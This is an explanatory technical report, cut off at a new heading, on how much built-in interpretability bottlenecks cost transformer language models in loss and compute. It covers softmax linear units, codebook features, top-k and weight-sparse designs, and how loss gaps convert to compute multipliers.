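# Performance costs of training models with built-in discrete or sparse bottlenecks

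## What a built-in bottleneck is and how its cost is measured

A built-in bottleneck is a constraint that limits what a neural network's activations, weights or routing can express while it trains. For example, a designer can require each internal state to be a combination of entries from a fixed list, allow only a few dozen units to be active at once, or hold nearly all the weights at zero. The aim is to make the network easier to understand, since the millions or billions of numerical weights in a trained network give little direct indication of how it reaches its outputs. Most attempts to understand networks start from a finished model, whereas a bottleneck makes the network learn in a simpler form from the start. The performance cost of a bottleneck is how much worse the network does than a dense baseline, an ordinary model trained without the constraint for comparison, or how much extra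 computation it needs to do equally well.

Opinions differ widely on how much a built-in bottleneck hurts performance. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng et al., 2026), a survey of such designs, argues that interpretability and performance are no longer mutually exclusive. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram et al., 2025) estimates that its weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times the compute of comparable dense models. The disagreement is smaller than it looks because the two papers consider different constraints and use different measures.

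### The parts of a transformer

The models concerned are mostly transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts, at each position, which token comes next. Every position carries a vector of numbers, the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, simplified a little, one layer performs two additions to the stream h:

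h′ = h + Attn(h), then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention step moves information between positions. Each attention head computes a query at the current position and scores it against a key at every earlier position. It turns the scores into weights that sum to one, uses them to take a weighted average of "value" vectors, and adds the result to the stream. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately and computes W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. The matrix W₁ projects the stream into a larger space, σ is a simple nonlinear function applied to each entry, and W₂ writes the result back. A common choice for σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of σ's output are the MLP's neurons, and a neuron's value on a given input is its activation.

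Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the original token embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. If a bottleneck constrains only the MLP, information can still bypass it through the stream.

Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the average over tokens of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats per token, and one that always gives it a tenth has a loss of 2.30. Many papers report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the loss. A loss of 2.30 nats is a perplexity of 10, equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely tokens. An extra 0.05 nats raises perplexity by about 5 per cent, whatever the initial loss.

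### Superposition, and why it predicts a cost

Interpretability researchers usually describe a network's internal states in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French", that corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. In the simplest case, each feature would have its own neuron. Some neurons are monosemantic, meaning that they respond to one concept, but many neurons in language models are polysemantic and respond to several unrelated concepts. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions.

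Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed the effect in small networks. They trained a network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually all present, the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90 per cent of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

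Overlap between the pentagon's directions produces false readings, called interference. Neighbouring directions lie 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 along each of its neighbours and at about −0.81 along the two directions on the far side. A ReLU removes the negative readings, and a small negative offset removes the positive ones but also shrinks the true value somewhat. This works as long as features seldom occur together, and it depends on the nonlinearity. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case with two features stored in one dimension, where a ReLU readout recovers both almost perfectly as they become rarer, while any linear readout misses at least half the variance of each.

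Text contains many rare features. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models contain information about people who presumably appear less than once in a million tokens, and a network that gave each such person a neuron would need a great many neurons. Superposition lets features overlap in the same neurons, so a small network can behave roughly like a much larger one. A bottleneck that prevents some of the overlap takes that capacity away, so Elhage and colleagues expected removing superposition to have "a large performance cost". In their toy models, a penalty on the total activation eliminated superposition but raised the loss. Their qualification, which later became important, was that performance clearly drops for a fixed number of neurons, but the real limit on a model is the amount of arithmetic, and a design that skips the arithmetic for inactive neurons might avoid much of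 the drop.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) quantifies this argument with a toy network of width m. Without overlap, the network represents at most the m most frequent features, and its loss is proportional to the total frequency of the features it leaves out. With strong overlap, it represents every feature, and the loss comes from interference between them. When many unit vectors share m dimensions, the largest squared overlap between them cannot fall below roughly 1/m, and the loss also falls as 1/m. Over a wide range of conditions, the no-overlap network improves more slowly with width. For example, if the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^1.5, its loss falls only as 1/√m. So in the toy model, banning overlap raises the loss by a larger factor as the network gets wider.

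Four families of openly available language models matched the 1/m pattern. But because the toy model has no transformer layers and practical bottlenecks prevent only part of the overlap, it is better evidence that bottlenecks reduce performance than of how much they reduce it.

Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, and that polysemantic neurons do not establish it, since they can arise even when a network has enough neurons for all its features. Shi and colleagues describe how features can be at right angles to one another but not aligned with the neurons, so that every neuron responds to a mixture of features even though no two features overlap. To the extent that this happens in real models, a bottleneck could align the features with the neurons and lose very little performance. The performance lost to a bottleneck is therefore indirect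 evidence of how much superposition contributed to the model's performance, although a poor training method can also cause a loss.

### What a bottleneck can restrict

The designs differ first in the thing they constrain.

| What the bottleneck restricts | The rule | What stays free |
|---|---|---|
| Activation values | A layer must build its output from a few vectors in a codebook, a learned list | The choice of entries, made afresh at each token |
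| Number of active units | A top-k activation keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero | The size of the activations that survive |
| Routing | In a mixture of experts, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks | Everything inside an expert, which is usually dense |
| Weights | Most entries of the weight matrices are exactly zero | The values of the remaining weights |
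| Final representation | The prediction must pass through a layer of named concepts | All the computation before that layer |

Bottlenecks differ just as much in how much of the network they cover. In the weight-sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues, the constraint applies to every weight and bias, including token embeddings, and only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero in the sparsest models. *The Journey Matters* (Jin, Humayun and colleagues, 2025), which aimed at efficiency, removed 20 to 80 per cent of the weights in the linear layers and left the embeddings dense. *TopK Language Models* (Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues, 2025) kept 64 of 1,024 or 2,048 units active in every layer except the last two, which it left unconstrained to preserve the model's expressive power. A concept bottleneck may occupy a single layer. Some versions add a side channel, an unconstrained path that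 carries what the named concepts miss, which recovers performance but gives up part of the guarantee. A small performance loss is much less impressive if most of the computation bypasses the bottleneck.

Researchers fit sparse autoencoders and similar tools to the activations of a finished model. This leaves the model's performance unchanged, but the resulting description in terms of sparse features is only approximate. A model with a built-in bottleneck computes with the sparse units directly, so there is no approximation error at that point, but the model may perform worse.

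### Training through a discrete choice

Gradient descent changes each weight according to the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. Many bottlenecks contain a step that makes this derivative useless for the weights in earlier layers. For example, if a layer replaces its output with the nearest codebook entry, a tiny change in the output almost never changes which entry is nearest. The derivative of this step is therefore zero nearly everywhere, so earlier layers receive no gradient.

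The usual remedy is the straight-through estimator. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) gave an early written account of it and credited the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. The network makes the discrete choice on the forward pass. On the backward pass, the training software treats that choice as if it were the identity function and passes the gradient back unchanged. For example, a unit might output 1 when its input is positive and 0 otherwise. If its input is 0.3 and the gradient of the loss with respect to its output is −0.2, the true gradient with respect to its input is zero. The estimator passes back −0.2 instead, so training pushes the input up.

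The result is not the gradient of the actual loss. The 2013 paper noted that the estimate has the right sign for a single layer of units, but that this is not guaranteed once it passes back through several layers. The estimate works in practice because an optimiser only needs a direction that tends to reduce the loss. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) makes this argument for an application far from language models. Common variants replace the identity with another smooth function.

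A top-k activation doesn't need the estimator, because the selected units have ordinary derivatives. However, units outside the top k get no gradient for that token, and a unit that is never selected stops learning.

Annealing, the second recurring device, deals with the start of training, when a hard constraint would select among units or weights that have not yet learned anything. The model begins dense and the constraint tightens gradually. Takahashi and colleagues write the activation as

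y = α f(x) + (1 − α) TopK(f(x))

where f is the ordinary activation function and α falls from 1 to 0 over the first fifth of training. At α = 0.5 a unit outside the top k still passes on half its value, and at α = 0 it passes on nothing. Takahashi and colleagues found that this greatly improved convergence, and they suspect the reason is that standard training recipes assume dense models. For weights, Gao and colleagues zero all but the largest entries of each matrix after every training step and lower the number they keep as training goes on. Jin and colleagues compared 80 schedules for pruning during training and got the best or nearly the best loss by starting a quarter of the way through the compute budget and finishing at three quarters.

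Both devices make the performance loss from a bottleneck harder to measure. The gap between a constrained network and its baseline reflects both what the network cannot express and what the training method failed to find. Gao and colleagues say this about their own models, in which many neurons end up dead, and they see considerable room for better optimisation. A published gap is therefore closer to an upper limit on the loss caused by the constraint itself, provided the baseline was well trained, which is easier than training the constrained network well.

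### Loss gaps and matched comparisons

The simplest measure is the loss gap, which is the constrained model's cross-entropy minus the baseline's on the same held-out text, in nats per token. Where a paper gives only perplexities, the gap is the natural logarithm of their ratio. One of the 24-layer top-k models of Takahashi and colleagues has a validation perplexity of 14.96, compared with 11.76 for its baseline, a gap of 0.24 nats. On Wikipedia text, the same two models score 25.93 and 15.99, which doubles the gap to 0.48 nats, so the choice of text can affect the gap as much as the choice of bottleneck.

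A gap also depends on which quantity a matched comparison holds equal. This can be total parameters, active parameters (those the model uses to process one token), training tokens, training compute, or the loss itself, and different choices can lead to opposite conclusions. For example, a network with a billion weights, of which a million are nonzero, will look wasteful next to a dense network with a billion weights but may look excellent next to one with a million. Both comparisons are legitimate, but the second ignores the effort of training a billion-weight network to find out which million weights to keep.

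Annealing makes the parameter count harder to define, because the number of weights changes during the run. Jin and colleagues therefore averaged the count over training. They compared four pairs of sparse and dense models, matched on average parameter count and number of training tokens, and the two models in each pair finished with similar losses. The standard estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, which Jin and colleagues scaled down in proportion to sparsity. But their software only masked the pruned weights and still carried out the full multiplication, so the models in each pair would have used equal compute only on ideal hardware that skips pruned weights.

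Sparse and dense models can also be compared at the same loss. Gao and colleagues did this with pretraining loss and found that circuits, the smallest sets of units and connections that can carry out a simple task, were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models. This is a fair way to measure the gain in interpretability, but it leaves out whatever extra compute the sparse models needed to reach that loss.

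Accuracy on downstream tests need not follow the loss. In the 24-layer top-k model just mentioned, accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests prediction of the last word of a passage, rose from 31.6 to 33.3 per cent despite the higher perplexity. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, it fell from 56.3 to 30.5 per cent. On Winogrande, where each question has two options, both models scored about 49 per cent, no better than chance. The loss averages over every token, most of them irrelevant to any particular test, whereas a multiple-choice score depends only on which option the model ranks highest. A small shift in probabilities can therefore change many answers or none. Small models already score near chance on many standard tests, which leaves little room for accuracy to fall, so the absence of a drop is weak evidence that a bottleneck does no harm.

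### From a loss gap to a compute multiplier

A loss gap of 0.05 nats is hard to judge on its own, so researchers convert it to a compute multiplier, which is the constrained model's training compute divided by the compute a dense model needs to reach the same loss. They estimate the dense model's compute by measuring how its loss falls with compute and finding where it matches the constrained model's loss. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) does this by interpolating between baselines, and *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) fits a power law to the baseline's training curve. Both papers report the inverse of the multiplier, so a ratio of 0.5 corresponds to a multiplier of 2.

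The conversion depends on where the models are on the curve. In fitted scaling laws, loss approaches a floor above zero, called the irreducible loss E. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) equates E with the entropy of natural text, the part that no model could predict. Training can remove only the loss above that floor, called the reducible loss.

In an invented example, the dense model's loss is L = E + K·C^(−0.15), where E is the irreducible loss, C is training compute and K is a constant. The constrained model is always exactly 0.05 nats worse at equal compute. If the dense model's reducible loss is R, the multiplier is (1 + 0.05/R)^(1/0.15), which grows as R shrinks.

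| Dense model's reducible loss (nats) | Compute, relative to the first row | Multiplier for a constant gap of 0.05 | Gap if the multiplier had stayed at 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | about 100 | 1.9 | 0.025 |
| 0.25 | about 10,000 | 3.4 | 0.013 |

The compute multiplier more than doubles over the range, even though the two models' loss curves would be parallel and the bottleneck's effect would look constant on a plot of loss. The multiplier stays constant only if the gap in loss shrinks in proportion to the reducible loss, as in the last column.

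Real loss curves are shallow enough that a small increase in loss can correspond to a large share of the training compute. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) applies the same conversion to a different kind of handicap and finds that a loss 2 to 4 per cent higher is equivalent to losing 19 to 33 per cent of the training compute, or a multiplier of about 1.2 to 1.5. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) points out that such a multiplier is measured at one reference budget and can change with the budget even when the two methods stay the same.

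The least reliable input is the floor, E, which nobody observes directly. If the exponent is held fixed, an error of up to 0.1 nats in either direction in E could put the multiplier in the last row of the example anywhere from 2.4 to 6.8.

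## Softmax linear units: an early claim of interpretability at almost no cost

In June 2022, researchers at the AI company Anthropic described a bottleneck that appeared to barely worsen performance. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) replaced the activation function in a transformer's MLP layers with one that favours a few large activations over many medium-sized ones. In most of their models, the share of neurons with a plausible meaning rose from about 35 to about 60 per cent, while the loss stayed within roughly 0.01 nats of the baseline's. They also found reasons to doubt that the bottleneck still restricted the model much once the loss had recovered.

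### How the activation function works

The baseline models used GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is close to x · sigmoid(1.7x), where the sigmoid turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. GeLU treats each neuron separately. The softmax function extends the sigmoid to many inputs: it exponentiates every entry of a vector and divides by the total, so the results sum to one. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, uses it in place of the sigmoid:

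SoLU(x) = x * softmax(x)

Here x is the vector of inputs to a layer's neurons, and the multiplication is entry by entry. Neuron i therefore outputs xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ). The denominator includes every neuron in the layer, so a large input to one neuron lowers the output of all the others.

For the inputs (4, 1, 4, 1), the exponentials are 54.6, 2.7, 54.6 and 2.7, which add up to 114.6. The softmax weights are therefore 0.476 for each large entry and 0.024 for each small one. Multiplying each input by its weight gives outputs of 1.9 and 0.024, so the large entries are now about 80 times the small ones, up from 4 times.

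SoLU also penalises a feature for being spread over several neurons. The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) have the same length, but SoLU turns the first into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which is about a quarter as long. This should discourage superposition and encourage the network to represent each important feature with its own neuron. SoLU shrinks the smaller activations but doesn't set them to zero.

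### The loss penalty and its repair

In preliminary experiments, plain SoLU made neurons much more interpretable but substantially reduced performance. The models performed like baselines 30 to 50 per cent smaller, and larger models lost more. With the number of training tokens held fixed, the SoLU models used roughly 1.4 to 2 times as much compute as the baselines they matched.

Elhage and colleagues then added a LayerNorm after the activation function. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and usually then applies a learned scale and offset. They hoped this would correct the scale of the activations and make training easier, and the penalty disappeared.

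They tested this version in models with 1 to 64 layers, or about 10 million to 50 billion parameters, each roughly four times the size of the last. They used the baseline's scaling curve to estimate how large a baseline would have to be to match each SoLU model's loss. A 1-billion-parameter SoLU model that matched a 2-billion-parameter baseline, for example, would score 2×. All the scores fell between 0.95× and 1.05×, and the 50-billion-parameter model scored 1.01×. In most cases, the losses differed by at most about 0.01 nats, on total losses of 1.6 to 3 nats. SoLU may do slightly better at larger sizes, but Elhage and colleagues thought the differences were more likely to be noise.

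Downstream tests gave similar results. SoLU seemed better at arithmetic and the baseline better at TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, but neither was consistently ahead across the seven kinds of task. The extra softmax slowed training by less than 1 per cent.

The comparison may slightly understate SoLU's performance, because the baseline's training settings came from earlier work on similar models and nobody had tuned them for SoLU. But the baselines lacked the extra LayerNorm. If that LayerNorm would have improved an ordinary model too, its benefit could be hiding a remaining performance loss from SoLU.

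### The blinded test of neurons

To measure interpretability, three of the authors looked at neurons without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, they read about 20 passages on which it fired strongly, with the firing highlighted. They had one to two minutes to decide whether a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music, explained at least 80 per cent of the strongest firings. They judged 60 neurons from the SoLU model and 60 from the baseline at each of five model sizes.

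| Model | Baseline neurons judged interpretable | SoLU neurons judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 16, 24 and 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers (50 billion parameters) | 33% | 42% |

With 60 neurons per model, the standard error on each difference is about 9 percentage points, so a gap of 25 points at four sizes in a row is convincing, but the 9-point gap at 64 layers could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues did not know why the benefit shrank. They suggested that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognise, or that something about deep models or their training may weaken the effect of SoLU itself.

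They also judged 60 neurons from a 16-layer model that had the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU. Its share of interpretable neurons was about halfway between the other two models' shares, so some of the improvement may come from the LayerNorm alone.

### Features hidden in small activations

The repair had a side effect. LayerNorm divides by the standard deviation, so multiplying its whole input by a positive number makes no difference to its output. If SoLU shrinks an entire vector because the activity was spread over many neurons, LayerNorm enlarges it again. The softmax denominator is also a single positive number shared by the whole layer, so it cancels:

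LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x * exp(x))

The softmax therefore changes the activations a researcher sees before the LayerNorm, but not what later layers receive. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could in principle train a model with the simpler function x * exp(x) and switch to SoLU afterwards.

A hypothetical layer of eight neurons shows what gets through a softmax linear unit. One feature puts an input of 4 into the first neuron. Another puts an input of 2 into each of the next four, so both input vectors have length 4. The last three neurons receive no input.

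| Features present | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Single-neuron feature | First neuron 3.55, others 0 | First neuron 2.65, others −0.38 |
| Spread feature | Its four neurons 0.44, others 0 | Its four neurons 1, others −1 |
| Both | First neuron 2.51, the four 0.17, others 0 | First neuron 2.63, the four −0.29, others −0.50 |

Someone who looked only at the SoLU output would probably dismiss the spread feature, since its largest activation is an eighth of the other feature's. After the LayerNorm, the two vectors have the same length, and later layers can read either feature easily. But when both features are present, the four neurons are only 0.21 above the silent ones, compared with 2 when the spread feature is alone.

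Elhage and colleagues suspected that real SoLU models contain two tiers of features, with neuron-aligned features dominating when present and unaligned features having a large effect only when no aligned feature is active. To check, they compared the passages that activated neurons at various strengths, before and after the LayerNorm. One author sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of the body. Weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words after the LayerNorm than before it. This was an informal check of one neuron, and the author knew which examples came from before the LayerNorm and which from after, but the team considered the effect too striking to be an artefact.

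The blinded test could not have detected these features, because the evaluators saw only passages on which the neuron fired strongly, as measured before the LayerNorm. A network can also hide a feature at low magnitude without any LayerNorm. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues found small networks in which a neuron took in one feature with a weight of 2 and another with a weight of magnitude one half. The output weights reversed these magnitudes, so both features ended up the same size in the output. Nearly all of the neuron's largest activations came from the first feature, so the neuron would have looked monosemantic to anyone who checked only those.

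The Anthropic researchers later added a note to the SoLU paper saying they had become more pessimistic about their test. Further experiments suggested that a neuron's strongest activations are a poor guide to whether it is monosemantic overall, at least when a model is designed to make those activations easy to explain. The rise from 35 to 60 per cent is therefore good evidence that SoLU makes strong activations easier to explain, but much weaker evidence that the neurons have only one meaning.

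### Whether the constraint still binds

If the LayerNorm restored performance by letting superposition back in, the lack of a performance loss may mean only that the bottleneck had stopped restricting the network. This explanation fits the order of events, since plain SoLU hurt performance and the loss disappeared after the addition of LayerNorm, which can carry the suppressed features through. Elhage and colleagues treated this as circumstantial evidence for superposition, and they believe superposition accounts for at least part of the recovery.

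The LayerNorm could account for some of the rest by fixing the scale, as originally proposed. When n neurons receive equal inputs, SoLU divides each of them by n, so a wide layer can produce very small outputs even if no features are hidden in them. This might also explain why plain SoLU hurt larger models more. Multiplying the SoLU output by a fixed constant would help separate the two explanations, because it would correct the overall scale without giving an extra boost to the vectors SoLU shrank most.

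Some evidence suggests that SoLU still restricts small models. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another and trained only a linear layer between them. They used SoLU and GeLU models of 9.4 and 13 million parameters. At every layer they tried, feeding SoLU features into a GeLU model raised the loss more than the reverse. Joining a SoLU model to itself worked better than joining a GeLU model to itself, so the difference wasn't because SoLU models are harder to join. Brown and colleagues conjecture that SoLU reduces the capacity of the hidden layers, but caution that the result may not hold for much larger models.

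So the constraint probably still has some effect, as it does in the eight-neuron example when both features are present. But the loss figures measure the combined effect of SoLU and LayerNorm, which together restrict the model much less than one would expect from the SoLU activations. The figures are therefore little help in estimating how much performance would drop if superposition were removed.

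On a more sceptical reading, a network can't become more interpretable without losing performance, because training strongly pushes it to use every neuron, and superposition is one way to do so. On this view, an interpretable model that matches its baseline has probably moved some features to parts of the network that nobody has examined. Adding neurons might not help, because a larger network could use them to draw finer distinctions and would still have more features than neurons.

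This argument assumes that superposition is what makes the neurons polysemantic. Part of SoLU's improvement may instead come from aligning features with neurons, which need not reduce performance. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, made toy networks more monosemantic without raising the loss by changing which of several solutions training reached.

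It is doubtful that this is possible in language models. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a later paper from Anthropic, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, yet individual neurons could still be polysemantic. To explain why, they consider a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the model predicts that token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82 nats. If it fires for two of the features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives a lower cross-entropy loss. The two solutions can be equally good under mean squared error,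 another common measure of loss, but language models are not trained that way. Bricken and colleagues had expected that monosemantic models would be possible but have much higher loss. They concluded instead that sparse activations could not make a language model fully monosemantic. If they are right, a bottleneck can reduce performance and still leave some neurons with several meanings.

The SoLU team accepted that there was "no free lunch" but still considered the design a net gain, because it let them understand many features they could not find before. They had made almost no progress on the early MLP layers of ordinary models. In SoLU models, they quickly found neurons for words split across several tokens, and separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. In a one-layer model, they found a neuron that fires on base64, a way of encoding data as text. They confirmed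 its role from its output weights, which raise the probability of random-looking strings and lower that of common English words.

That reply is persuasive for research that aims to discover some of a model's features, but much less so for safety claims that something is absent. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues hoped that a complete list of a model's features would help researchers show that it has no mechanism for, say, deliberate deception. A SoLU model could make such a list look complete when it isn't, and the SoLU team warned of a false sense of understanding.

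SoLU never became common, and later papers describe it differently. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, still credit it with making neurons more interpretable without hurting language modelling performance. According to *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024), it mostly pushed polysemanticity into other neurons and the LayerNorm. The second description fits the evidence better, and Barez and colleagues see the LayerNorm problem as a reason to constrain the whole network, not just one part. Later designs, including top-k gates, used exact sparsity, which sets the smaller activations to zero so that a LayerNorm cannot enlarge them.

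## Quantized hidden states: codebook features and Transformer Programs

Making the hidden states discrete, so that each unit is either on or off, also prevents models from encoding features in small activations. Two groups trained such transformers in 2023. Codebook features restrict the output of an attention head or MLP to a sum of vectors from a learned list. Transformer Programs restrict every internal variable to discrete values, which lets software convert the trained model into Python code. Language models with codebooks had losses between 0 and 0.62 nats above the baseline's, depending on the setting. Transformer Programs matched ordinary transformers on some small tasks but did much worse on harder ones.

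### How a codebook layer works

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, inserted codebooks into the attention heads or MLPs of a transformer. They call the vectors in a codebook codes. When the head or MLP produces an activation vector a, the codebook layer compares it with every code c by cosine similarity:

sim(a, c) = a · c / (|a| |c|)

The similarity is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions, whatever their lengths. The layer picks the k codes with the highest similarity and outputs their sum in place of a.

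For example, suppose the codes are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and k is 2. The activation (3, 1) has similarities of 0.95, 0.32, −0.95 and 0.82, so the layer outputs (1, 0) + (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, 0.8). It gives the same output for (30, 10) and for any other vector with the same two nearest codes. A code can't be weakly active, so this design prevents models from carrying features in small activations the way SoLU models could. But later layers can still respond to particular combinations of codes, so a single code need not have a meaning of its own.

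The training loss is the usual cross-entropy plus a reconstruction loss, the mean squared difference between the codebook's input and its output. Cosine similarity ignores length, so nothing in the selection step stops the codes from growing, and Tamkin and colleagues found that this could make training unstable. The reconstruction loss keeps the codes close to the activations they replace. Its gradient updates only the codes, because letting it reach the rest of the network damaged the model's abilities. They used the straight-through estimator to train through the discrete choice of codes, and codes outside the top k get no gradient for that token.

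Each attention head has its own codebook, which is applied to the head's output before it enters the residual stream. An MLP codebook sits between the MLP and the stream, so the second addition in a layer becomes h″ = h′ + Codebook(MLP(h′)). The stream itself has no codebook. This preserves the direct path through the network, which helps to train deep models, but it also lets a model with codebooks only on its attention heads add unquantized MLP outputs to the stream.

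A choice of one code from 10,000 carries log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits. Eight codes carry about 91 bits and 100 codes about 804. A vector of 1,024 numbers takes up 16,384 bits at 16 bits per number, or 4,096 bits in a low-precision 4-bit format. But a layer with 16 attention heads has 16 codebooks, so with eight codes per head (k = 8) the heads can together pass on about 1,456 bits per token. At k = 64 the total is nearly 8,900 bits, more than the 4-bit vector can hold.

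### The loss in language models

Tamkin and colleagues inserted codebooks into pretrained dense language models and finetuned the whole network, which took much less compute than training from scratch. Their larger model was a 24-layer, 410-million-parameter Pythia model that had been pretrained on about 300 billion tokens. They finetuned it with codebooks on about 490 million tokens of Wikipedia text from the WikiText-103 dataset. For comparison, they also finetuned two dense models: the same 410-million-parameter model without codebooks, and a 160-million-parameter Pythia model.

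| Model | Loss (nats per token) | Loss gap | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 410M | 2.41 | 0 | 50.5% |
| Attention codebooks, k = 64 | 2.55 | 0.14 | 48.4% |
| MLP codebooks in 16 groups, k = 64 | 2.57 | 0.16 | 48.5% |
| Dense, 160M | 2.72 | 0.31 | 46.8% |
| Attention codebooks, k = 8 | 2.74 | 0.33 | 46.7% |
| MLP codebooks, k = 100 | 3.03 | 0.62 | 42.5% |

With eight codes per head, the 410M model performed slightly worse than a dense model well under half its size. If compute is proportional to parameters, that is a compute multiplier of roughly 2.6, not counting the codebooks. At the default 10,000 codes each, the attention codebooks add about 246 million parameters. Searching them also slows the model, which processed 69 per cent fewer tokens per second than the dense 410M model, or 51 per cent fewer with a library for fast similarity search.

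Tamkin and colleagues describe this as only "modest degradation in performance". That is fair for the models with k = 64, but a gap of 0.33 nats raises perplexity by 39 per cent. Every codebook model in the table constrains only the attention heads or only the MLPs, so half of each layer remains unconstrained.

A single codebook for the whole MLP output did badly even with k = 100 codes, and raising k further gave diminishing returns. Splitting the output into 16 chunks, each with its own codebook, cut the gap from 0.62 to 0.16 nats. But the grouped version also used a learning rate ten times higher for the codes. That change alone raised accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points in that model, and the total improvement was 6 points. The ungrouped codebook may therefore have done badly mostly because of poor training settings.

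The smaller language model had one layer and 21 million parameters, and was trained on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by a language model. With an MLP codebook at k = 100, its loss was 1.57, the same as the finetuned dense model's. With attention codebooks at k = 8, its loss was 1.66, which is 0.09 higher. Both codebook models had a lower loss than the original model's 1.82, but the original had not been finetuned, so the finetuned dense model is the right baseline. The MLP result is real, but the test was easy, with one bottleneck in one layer and very simple text. In the 24-layer model, MLP codebooks produced the largest gap of all.

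These gaps may not predict how a model would perform if it had codebooks throughout pretraining. The closest evidence comes from Tamkin and colleagues, who trained a randomly initialised network with attention codebooks on WikiText alone. Its next-token accuracy was 38.5 per cent, compared with 46.2 per cent for a network that started from the pretrained weights. They give no result for a dense network trained from scratch in the same way, so the missing pretraining could account for most of the difference.

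### A small loss gap that hid a large failure

Tamkin and colleagues also trained models on sequences from a finite-state machine, a system that moves between a fixed set of states according to known rules. Their machine has 100 states, numbered 00 to 99. Each state has 10 randomly chosen successors, and the machine moves to each with probability 0.1. The model receives the state numbers one digit at a time, so the sequence 18, 00, 39 becomes 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9. To predict well, it must infer the current state and have learned that state's successors.

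They then generated sequences from each model and counted how many of the transitions the machine would have allowed.

| Codebooks | Loss (nats per token) | Next-token accuracy | Valid transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.179 | 46.4% | 96.8% |
| Attention only, k = 1 | 1.180 | 46.3% | 96.4% |
| Attention and MLP, k = 1 | 1.269 | 45.3% | 63.7% |
| Attention and MLP, k = 4 | 1.204 | 46.0% | 76.3% |
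| Attention and MLP, k = 16 | 1.183 | 46.3% | 91.5% |
| Attention and MLP, k = 128 | 1.178 | 46.4% | 95.8% |

With one code per codebook throughout the network, the loss rose by only 0.09 nats and next-token accuracy fell by about one point, but the share of valid transitions fell from 97 to 64 per cent. At k = 16 the loss gap was only 0.004 nats, but the model still made more than twice as many invalid moves as the baseline.

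This is hard to see in the averages because most of the loss is unavoidable. Even a perfect model can't predict which of the 10 successors comes next. That uncertainty adds ln 10 (2.30 nats) of loss per transition, or about 1.15 nats per digit. The dense model is 0.03 nats above this minimum and the strictest codebook model is 0.12 nats above it, so the codebook model's reducible loss is about four times the dense model's.

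A gap of 0.09 nats per digit is 0.18 nats per transition. If all of it came from probability wasted on forbidden moves, about an additional one in six transitions would go wrong. The measured drop was twice that, perhaps because the models were continuing their own output and each mistake made the next one more likely. In ordinary text, too, most of the loss comes from unpredictable choices. A bottleneck could badly damage a rare but important ability, such as tracking a variable in a program, while adding only a few hundredths of a nat to the average loss.

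In the attention-only model, using one code per head had almost no effect on performance as long as the MLPs were not quantized. This shows that a bottleneck may reduce performance very little when information can bypass it. The same design produced valid transitions only 52 per cent of the time when training started from random weights instead of a trained dense network.

### What the codes represented

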